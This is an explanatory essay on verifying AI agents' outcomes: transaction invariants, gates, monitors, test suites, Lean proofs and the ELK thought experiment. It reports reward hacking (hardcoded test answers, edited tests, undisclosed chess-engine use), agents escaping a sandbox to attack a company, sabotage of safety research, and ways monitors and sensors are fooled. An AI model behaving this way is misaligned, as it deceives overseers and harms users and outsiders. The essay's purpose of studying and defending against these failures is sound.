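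Suppose a shop gives an agent a refund tool, with the invariant that total refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid:

refunds already made + new refund ≤ amount paid

A customer has paid $120. The agent looks up the order, sees no refunds and plans to return the full amount. Before it acts, a human colleague refunds $50 for late delivery. The agent's plan is now wrong, though its reasoning was sound when it looked up the order.

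1. The agent requests a refund of $120. The program reads the order again and finds the $50 refund. Since 50 + 120 = 170, it refuses, and replies that at most $70 remains.

2. The agent requests $70. The payment company receives the request, but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees a timeout error and plans to try again.

3. Before allowing a second attempt, the program tests the postcondition, which is that the order shows a $70 refund bearing this request's reference number. It would not be enough to look for any refund, because the colleague's $50 would pass that test.

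4. If the answer is true, the program tells the agent that the refund is complete. If it is false, the program sends the request again with the same reference number, so that the payment company can ignore it if the first one turns up late. If it is unknown, the program waits and reads again, and eventually asks a person.

The invariant alone might not have prevented a double payment. If the first $70 had not yet appeared in the shop's records, a second $70 would have passed the check, and the customer would have received $190 in total.

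The same thing can happen if two agents each request $70 at the same moment and the program checks both requests before recording either. The database therefore has to perform the check and the change as a single step, called a transaction, so that the second request is checked against a total that includes the first. If an action changes several records and a postcondition fails partway through, a transaction also lets the database discard all the changes, which is called rollback.

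An invariant on the total also catches harm that a limit on each action would miss. A $100 limit per refund would let an agent pay out $180 in three refunds of $60, but the invariant would block the third. However, it can't show whether the customer deserved any refund.

### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking actions made an agent more useful in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's tools would carry out any properly formatted request, even one that broke the airline's rules. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

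Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short programs that check the database before a change and block the change if it would break a particular rule. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each, and the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain in success rate. With the more capable GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

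In one task, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the rules did not allow. The gate checked the booking record and did not use what the customer said. Agents with gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without gates succeeded at most once in 16.

The gates varied greatly in quality. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage gate were. Of the five candidate gates tested, only the cancellation gate's removal lowered the success rate. Gates also did not help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so success on new tasks might be lower.

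If a gate crashed, the system let the action go ahead. Auto GCAS similarly switches off after an equipment fault, but a mistaken intervention in flight could kill the pilot. Delaying a booking cancellation by a few minutes does little harm, so an agent's gates could often block the action when they crash.

A refusal can also leave an agent stuck. In one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan that a program checks against formal rules before any tool runs. If a monitor later blocks a step, the agent can see from the plan what else it can do. One rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent cannot make it up. Across 207 tasks and four models, the system never broke a formal rule, though this result covers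 only rules that people had managed to write down and check. It completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative.

### Checking before trying again

Mansoor and colleagues tested the postcondition half of the design. Their agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice, in a simulated system that sometimes lost replies, showed changes late or completed only part of an action. They ran 300 trials, half with an agent that retried after an error and half with a program that checked first.

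At the highest fault level, checking raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. On the invoice task, success was already 96%, but the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the fall in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The simple agent was also a weak baseline, because it was instructed to retry without checking.

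The choice of postcondition also matters a great deal. With checking, every run of the customer task at the highest fault level counted as a success, even though a fifth contained a duplicate action. The success score evidently did not penalise all duplicates.

A smaller comparison suggests that the check mattered more than the retry. An agent that retried blindly succeeded about 58% of the time. One that checked whether the action had worked, and gave up if it had not, succeeded about 80% of the time. One that checked and then retried succeeded about 72% of the time, possibly because every retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

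### Steps that each look safe

An agent might read customer records, save a summary and email it to an outside address. Each step can be an ordinary part of the job, but together the steps may leak private data. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such sequences. They recorded 357 runs of Claude agents on 40 simulated tasks and gave each step a risk level based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible.

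They then counted how often agents moved from each level to the others. From "mild" risk, 13% of steps led straight to a violation. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of a violation within five steps would be

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

The full calculation gives 46%, because some agents first move to levels where the risk per step is lower. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps of reaching mild risk was 85%, while in system administration and debugging it was below 5% from any level.

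A monitor based on these probabilities caught 94.7% of the violations in 72 test runs, an average of 3.7 steps before they occurred, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model judging each step by itself caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

The monitor's success is less impressive than it looks. Of the 357 runs, 186 ended in a violation, and 180 of those were communication or data-handling tasks. A rule that flagged every task of those two types, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori also counted a violation whenever an agent read sensitive data and then used an outside connection irreversibly. They did not check whether the message contained the data. All 100 communication runs counted as violations, including any in which the agent had removed the private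 details. These problems weaken the study's results more than its main idea, that a check should keep track of what the agent has already done.

### False trips on harmless runs

General rules don't have to be rewritten for each application. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules on recordings of agents under attack. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one collection and 70.1% of the successful attacks in another.

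The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. In banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking routinely involves payments. If one run in a thousand were an attack, the rules would stop more than 400 harmless runs for each attack they caught. Kekatos and colleagues blame the recordings more than the rules. The recordings rarely noted approvals, so a rule that should have checked whether anyone had approved a payment could only check whether the action was a payment. A company that logs its approvals could expect fewer false alarms, though the study does not measure how many fewer.

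Better records create a risk if an attacker can write in them. One line of planted text made a simple check on the source of payment details miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the details only from the lookup that produced them closed this gap.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop in completed tasks. The system, built at Meta, logs every action before it runs and lets separate programs vote on it. A fixed rule, combined with a language model that could overrule it, stopped every unwanted action by one model in a standard set of attacks, while the agent completed 3% fewer ordinary tasks. The language model reduces false trips but brings back some of the dependence on reasoning that the fixed rule avoided.

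### When old information is still good enough

A check can also trip falsely if it assumes that any change since the agent last looked makes the agent's plan unsafe. Many databases give each record a version number that goes up with every change, and a simple check refuses an action if the number has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset that has passed its tests and is ready for release. An auditor's note and a failed test both raise the version number, but only the failed test should stop the release.

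Zheng and colleagues made changes of both kinds to a real database just before an action took effect. When the change was harmless, a version check blocked 80% of the actions, and a check that tripped on any change in the system blocked all of them. A check on the specific facts that made the action safe blocked none. All three checks blocked every unsafe action that was detectable from those facts.

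However, the more selective check missed all five hazards that depended on facts outside its list. Designers therefore have to choose between a check that often stops harmless work and one that catches only the hazards they foresaw.

The study also shows why the version check should not rely on the agent to report the version number. When the check used the number the agent reported, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, compared with none when it used the number the system had recorded. One small model reported a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

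The timing of a check matters as much as the source of its facts. When a program checked the facts and then made the change in a separate step, 45.5% of actions were unsafe if other changes arrived in between, the same rate as with no check.

State checks miss harms that leave every database record correct, such as when an agent gives a customer bad advice, promises something the company will not do, or puts a private detail in a polite email. Detecting these harms requires judging what the text means, which usually takes a person or another language model, though another model may make the same errors as the agent.

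### Which harms to block and which to undo

Whether someone can still reverse a harm after a check fires depends on the action and on how the system stores its data.

| Action | How to reverse it | Where the main check belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing records within a transaction | The database discards the changes | Before the transaction becomes final |
| Deleting data that the host keeps for 48 hours | Restore it in time | Afterwards, well within the 48 hours |
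| Deleting data along with its only backups | Often impossible | Before the deletion |
| Refunding too much | Ask the customer to return the money | Before the payment |
| Sending private data to an outsider | Impossible | Before the message goes out |

Restoring an earlier copy works best when the agent was the only one using the system. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that nobody can return a whole company's systems to an earlier state after one agent's mistake, because other people and programs have gone on using them. Restoring last night's copy of an order database, for example, would erase this morning's orders. The alternative is a compensating action, a new step that offsets the mistake, such as recreating deleted records one by one. This requires a log of the agent's actions, stored where the agent cannot delete it.

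Reversible actions can be checked less strictly beforehand. If an agent wrongly archives a few old records, a count an hour later can reveal the mistake, and someone can restore them. Requiring approval for every reversible change would cause many false alarms for little benefit, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, much as the Therac-25 operators learned to press "P" to get past error messages. Approvals are better kept for payments, outside messages and permanent deletions.

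Designers can also make more actions reversible. Railway's 48-hour undo window gives the owner time to notice that an agent has deleted a database, although it does not make the deletion less likely. Email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes while a program compares the recipient with an approved list. The delay must be longer than the check takes, and the agent must not be able to skip the delay. PocketOS lost its database for 30 hours because the website had an undo window but the route the agent used did not.

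## Tests and proof checkers for AI-written work

When an agent writes a program, the usual outcome check is a test suite. This is a set of short programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A test for a tax calculator might enter an income of £30,000 and check the tax it calculates. The result does not depend on how confident the agent was or how carefully it reasoned.

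A test suite covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. Testing still works fairly well when the author is trying to write correct code, because an honest mistake usually affects many inputs and the suite probably includes at least one of them. It works much less well when the author is only trying to pass the tests.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a company asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. It supplies three tests: [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3], [5, 4] should become [4, 5], and an empty list should stay empty. This code passes all three:

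```
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if numbers == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    return []
```

The code checks for two of the test lists and returns a stored answer for each. It returns an empty list for any other input, which is correct for the third test but wrong for every other list.

This is an example of reward hacking, or gaming by an AI system. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on passing tests, training strengthens whatever behaviour passes them, whether or not the work is good, just as a hospital judged on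 its survival rate benefits from a high rate whether or not its care is good.

Training can produce behavior that nobody intended. MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, describes a harmless case at OpenAI in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The model that scored outputs during training gave higher scores to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to train new models, several of which mentioned the creatures excessively.

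Shortcuts have the largest advantage over honest attempts on tasks that a model finds hard. If an honest attempt passes 10% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time, the shortcut earns nine times the reward on average. A reviewer could cancel the reward for every shortcut they notice, but they would have to notice more than eight in nine before honest attempts earned more on average.

A perfect score also doesn't show what the model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This would lower its score only if someone moved the coin.

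### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates vary widely across the 20 models compared, as these five show.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
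| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. This definition is broader than gaming a test suite. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

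The ranking of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap between the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the gap between them and the lowest-scoring models. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model with a low average can still behave badly in some settings. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which Astra, apparently in a slightly earlier version, had to play chess against a very strong program as a test of its own ability. In all 20 games, it got its moves from a chess engine available on the computer and never disclosed this in its final report. Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, but that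 does not explain why it left the engine out of the report.

Seeing a teammate's cheating accepted can also make an agent more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, running on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% cheated. When later given a new task and an empty record, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record.

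Cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 found high rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating; one found it in 0.3% of logs.

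*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task as cheating. It used a language model to search the records for such actions, and describes its figures as lower bounds because the model may have missed some.

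Gaming a score can also harm outsiders. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

It is harder to know how often agents cheat in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

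### The 2025 studies

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. The models understood what users wanted and, when asked, disavowed the kind of cheating they had just done, so asking a model whether it would cheat was a poor way to find out.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used coding tasks that no program could pass while following the instructions, so researchers no longer had to decide case by case whether a model had cheated. They took tasks from two standard benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, so that a test required 3 where the instructions implied 2. In the other they kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so that the code had to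 give two different answers to the same question. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass meant that the model had taken a shortcut.

On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, passed 76% of tasks with an altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The second figure is stronger evidence because a model might mistake one altered answer for a change in the requirements, but code that gives two answers to the same question is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. On short programming puzzles with an altered answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

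The models used four main methods. Some edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others stored the expected answers, as the sorting function does, or wrote code that changed its answer when a test called it again. The most inventive method was to redefine equality so that the comparison always succeeded.

Stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the code, which is harder to gain in a difficult project.

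Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the link between strength and cheating no longer holds in the same way, because some of the strongest models now have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tracker. But the fall from 54% to 0.8% is not a fair measure of progress, because agents can succeed honestly in Gray Swan's scenarios but not in ImpossibleBench. Comparing models on the same test is safer. In the tracker, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%.

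### What else a model learns by cheating

Anthropic's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) found that models that learned to cheat during training also misbehaved in situations far from any test. They sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitoring, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues, and some pretended to share their developer's aims. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that one model, working on a tool to detect misaligned models, produced a weakened version, probably to avoid being caught.

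Anthropic then tried to correct the behaviour by training the model on human feedback. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so someone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed worked better. They still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the other bad behaviour. A likely explanation is that a model learns it is the sort of agent that breaks rules when it cheats against instructions, but with permission it learns only how to pass a badly designed test. This approach limits the damage from a weak check, but the check still needs fixing because the model still cheats.

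### Hiding or locking the tests

The simplest remedy is to hide the tests from the model. The sorting function above would then fail almost any test, because the model would not know which answers to store. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. The few remaining passes seemed to come from code broad enough to handle unexpected tests.

Hiding the tests also lowered honest success on the original tasks. Tests often specify details that the instructions leave out, such as the exact wording of an error message, and a model that cannot see the tests has to guess those details. Clearer instructions should recover some of the loss.

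Hidden tests do not detect when an agent has copied the official solution, because the copied code is correct and passes every test. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this "solution contamination", a term that covers any case where an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. A user who only wants working code may not mind, but someone trying to measure the agent's ability gets a false result.

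A milder option is to let the model read the tests but not change them. Zhong and colleagues did this by restoring the original tests before scoring. The rate of honest success recovered, and editing the tests no longer worked. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, because over 79% of the Claude models' cheating on the contradictory tests involved editing them. It helped less with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which regularly used all four methods of cheating. Read-only tests would not stop the sorting function either, because its author only needs to read the tests.

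Feedback involves a similar trade-off, because each failed test helps an honest model find its mistake but also gives any model another reason to try a shortcut. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after a failed test, average honest success rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%.

### Random tests of an invariant

Programmers can also generate new random inputs for every run, so there is no fixed set of answers to store. They usually don't know the right output for a random input, so they test an invariant instead. For example, a sorting function's output must be in order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

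A test for a sorting function has to check both that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same numbers as the input. A function that always returns an empty list would pass a test of order alone, and one that returns its input unchanged would pass a test of contents alone. Checking both catches the empty-list function on any list that contains a number. The function that returns its input unchanged still passes if the input is already in order, which happens 1 time in 120 for a random list of five different numbers.

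If a program is wrong on a fraction f of random inputs, the chance that n tests all miss the fault is

P(miss) = (1 − f)ⁿ

When a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests miss it 37% of the time and 500 miss it 0.7% of the time. Random tests are therefore very good at exposing code that works only on a few known examples, but poor at finding a fault that affects one input in a million.

ImpossibleBench did not test this remedy, so it doesn't show how the remedy affects cheating or honest success. In principle it should do little harm to honest work, because the model can still see the invariant and honest programs fail only if they contain real mistakes. The main limit is that someone has to find a suitable invariant. Sorting has an obvious one, but a request to make a web page easier to use does not.

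### Clearer instructions

Instructions are very easy to change, but their effects vary more than those of any other remedy. On programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions. Its cheating fell to 1% when it was told to question the tests and to stop and explain if they were wrong. The same change reduced o3's cheating from over 85% to 33%. The stricter instructions made no significant difference to honest success on the original puzzles. But on the larger software projects, they reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

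In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, listing the forbidden actions and threatening automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. The instruction also shifted some cheating from searching the web to probing the test system. In a case that MIRI reports, cheating rose from 80% to 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

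Hoang had more success with a linked page that defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning. Astra then played five games without using the chess engine and lost them all. Its earlier record of 19 wins and a draw had reflected the engine's strength, so the losses were a more accurate measure of Astra's own ability. Five games are too few to show that the definition would always work, but they suggest that some apparent cheating comes from a vague request.

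### Permission to report an impossible task

A model has no honest way to finish an impossible task if it must submit something and gets another failure message each time it does. Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by asking for human help instead. On the contradictory software tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Honest success on the original tasks fell slightly, presumably because models sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

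Every task in that experiment was impossible, so asking for help was always right. In ordinary work most tasks are possible, and each unnecessary request takes up someone's time. Such a request is equivalent to a false trip, but it does much less harm than accepting code that only appears to work.

Review by a second language model is less dependable. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software projects, well below the eight in nine needed in the training example above. One monitor accepted code that contradicted the instructions because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility", meaning support for older versions. Outcome checks are meant to avoid this weakness by not relying on the agent's reasons.

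Catching one agent cheating may not stop the others. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. Removing rejected work from a team's shared records would probably work better than leaving it visible with a warning.

### How Lean checks a proof

Hidden tests stop working once the model learns what is in them, but a proof checker still works when the model can see everything, including the exact condition it has to meet.

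Lean, which appeared in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

The prover, a person or an AI model, can look for a proof by any method, including guesswork. Lean turns the result into a complete chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step. For example, if the proof has established that "if n is even, then n² is even" and that "n is even", the kernel accepts "n² is even". If the proof has not established that n is even, the kernel rejects the step, however obvious it seems and however well the prover explains it.

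A small kernel is easier for people to inspect. The programs that help find proofs can be large and full of mistakes, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it with a separate program, which protects against a mistake in the kernel.

Lean can also be used to prove facts about programs. For the sorting function, the statement to prove would be that the output for every possible list is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. No valid proof exists for the code that stores two answers, because the statement is false for that code. Even a model that had read the statement and studied every rule of the kernel could not get a proof accepted, however many times it tried, unless it found a fault in the checker.

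De Moura, Lean's creator, illustrates the difference between testing and proof with a general-purpose AI model that rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean. The new version passed its test suite, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input.

### Weak points around the kernel

The checker can be faulty, and Lean's developers have had to fix a bug that affected the kernel's ability to reject false proofs. A more ordinary problem is an unfinished proof. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and it then accepts everything built on that step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also warns about commands that hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Authors can also add axioms, assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A program can easily search for all three, and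 noze found none of them in the main files of the ten results it examined, apart from Lean's three standard axioms.

Someone also has to run the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes Anthropic asking the blog's author to look at a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had 13 million lines of code, and the author's own computer ran out of memory. The author would not vouch for anything until the code compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

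In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the checking works, because three papers picked at random would all lack code about 17% of the time, and these three shared one error. The way Lean's kernel checks proofs is a better reason to trust them.

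### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but it cannot check whether that is the statement people intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The Lean statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

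That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and the failure would lead someone to check it again. A mistake that makes the statement true and easy to prove is worse. If an author excluded zero but also wrongly required c to be smaller than a, then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a short proof, but it would not be a proof of Fermat's theorem. Similarly, if someone specified a sorting function but forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, a model could correctly prove that a function returning an empty list meets the specification.

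A person who knows Lean can usually compare a statement with the original in a few minutes, but it takes much longer when the statement depends on ideas that Lean's main library does not yet define. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most intricate ones.

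According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that those definitions are right. This makes sense for many mistakes. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and unprovable. But a definition that included too many groups would not make that claim false, so a successful proof is weaker evidence against such errors.

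Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had verified the proof of the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it had.

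The risk is greater when one model writes both the statement and the proof, because it can weaken the statement to make the proof easier, much as a coding agent can edit its tests. A person can prevent this by writing or approving the statement first and not letting the prover change it. The person still has to read the statement carefully, but a specification for sorting has only two conditions, even if the program and its proof run to thousands of lines.

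## Systems that can alter their own sensors

Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof no matter what a model says about it, but most outcome checks depend on a physical sensor or a stored record, and a system that can reach the sensor or record may be able to change what it shows. The Therac-25's dose chambers read low by accident, but a system that chooses actions for their effect on a reading might produce a false reading because that is the easiest way to get a good score, even if nobody designed the system to deceive.

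### Bostrom's tripwires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers how people could control an AI far more capable than themselves. One of his proposals is a tripwire, a term he uses for more than outcome checks. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, developers would test the system without its knowledge and switch it off if it exceeded a set limit. The tests might cover behaviour, such as an attempt to contact the outside world; ability, such as a sudden jump in skill; or the content of the system's processing. Developers could also set up a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity that only a system with undesirable aims should take.

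Tripwires are useful during development because the system may still be weak enough to stop, and a shutdown gives the developers time to find out what went wrong. Bostrom does not expect them to contain a superintelligence for long. A system that foresees the test can behave well until it is over, or interfere with the tripwire itself. Repeated use can also make a tripwire less informative. If developers adjust and restart the system after each shutdown until the tripwire stops triggering, they may have removed only the signs it detects and not the danger.

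In a review quoted in the reading guide, the science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom paid too little attention to cutting the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That might well work, but someone has to know there is a reason to do it, and the operators may see nothing wrong if the system controls what the sensors show.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this difficulty into a thought experiment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, published their report. In their story, an AI operates a building full of locks, sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate or follow. The AI chooses what to do in three steps:

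1. A prediction model takes the camera's view so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan.

2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements.

3. A search program goes through many plans and picks the one with the best predicted judgement.

Because the score depends only on the video, a plan that keeps the diamond safe scores the same as one that leaves a convincing picture of a diamond on the screen. If the best plan for protecting the diamond has a 90% chance of stopping the thieves, and another plan has a 99% chance of making the camera show a diamond whether or not one is there, the second plan scores higher and the search picks it.

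However, the prediction model must contain some information about the deception, because it could not predict what a compromised camera would show unless its calculations reflected, in some form, that the camera had stopped showing the room. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. If people could extract it from the model, they could reject the plan without understanding how the deception worked.

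### Two reporters

The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in cases people cannot follow.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". The direct translator locates the diamond and reports which category its position falls into. The human simulator ignores most of that information. It works out what a person would conclude from seeing the plan and the predicted video, and reports that.

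| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and the training data contains no examples of that kind, because people cannot label a deception they have not noticed. With 10,000 correctly labelled examples, both reporters would score 100%, so the score would not favour the honest one. If people mislabelled 20 of those examples, the human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and still score 100%, while the direct translator would score 99.8%.

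*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a general version of this argument. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, any agent that performs as well as possible will learn to give the answers the evaluator would accept. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the result may still be such an agent if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. It covers only training methods that do not favor one equally capable agent over another, so it does not rule out methods that also examine the model's internals.

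Christiano and colleagues tried to use harder examples to distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from one that says what human watchers would believe. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that copied the watchers would get some of these examples wrong, but one that simulated a better-informed person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get them right. The simulating reporter would still fail if the AI's plan relied on something that no human understands.

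Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator outputs "yes" for every video that shows a diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter picks at random among the stories that fit the video, which makes its answers varied but no more truthful.

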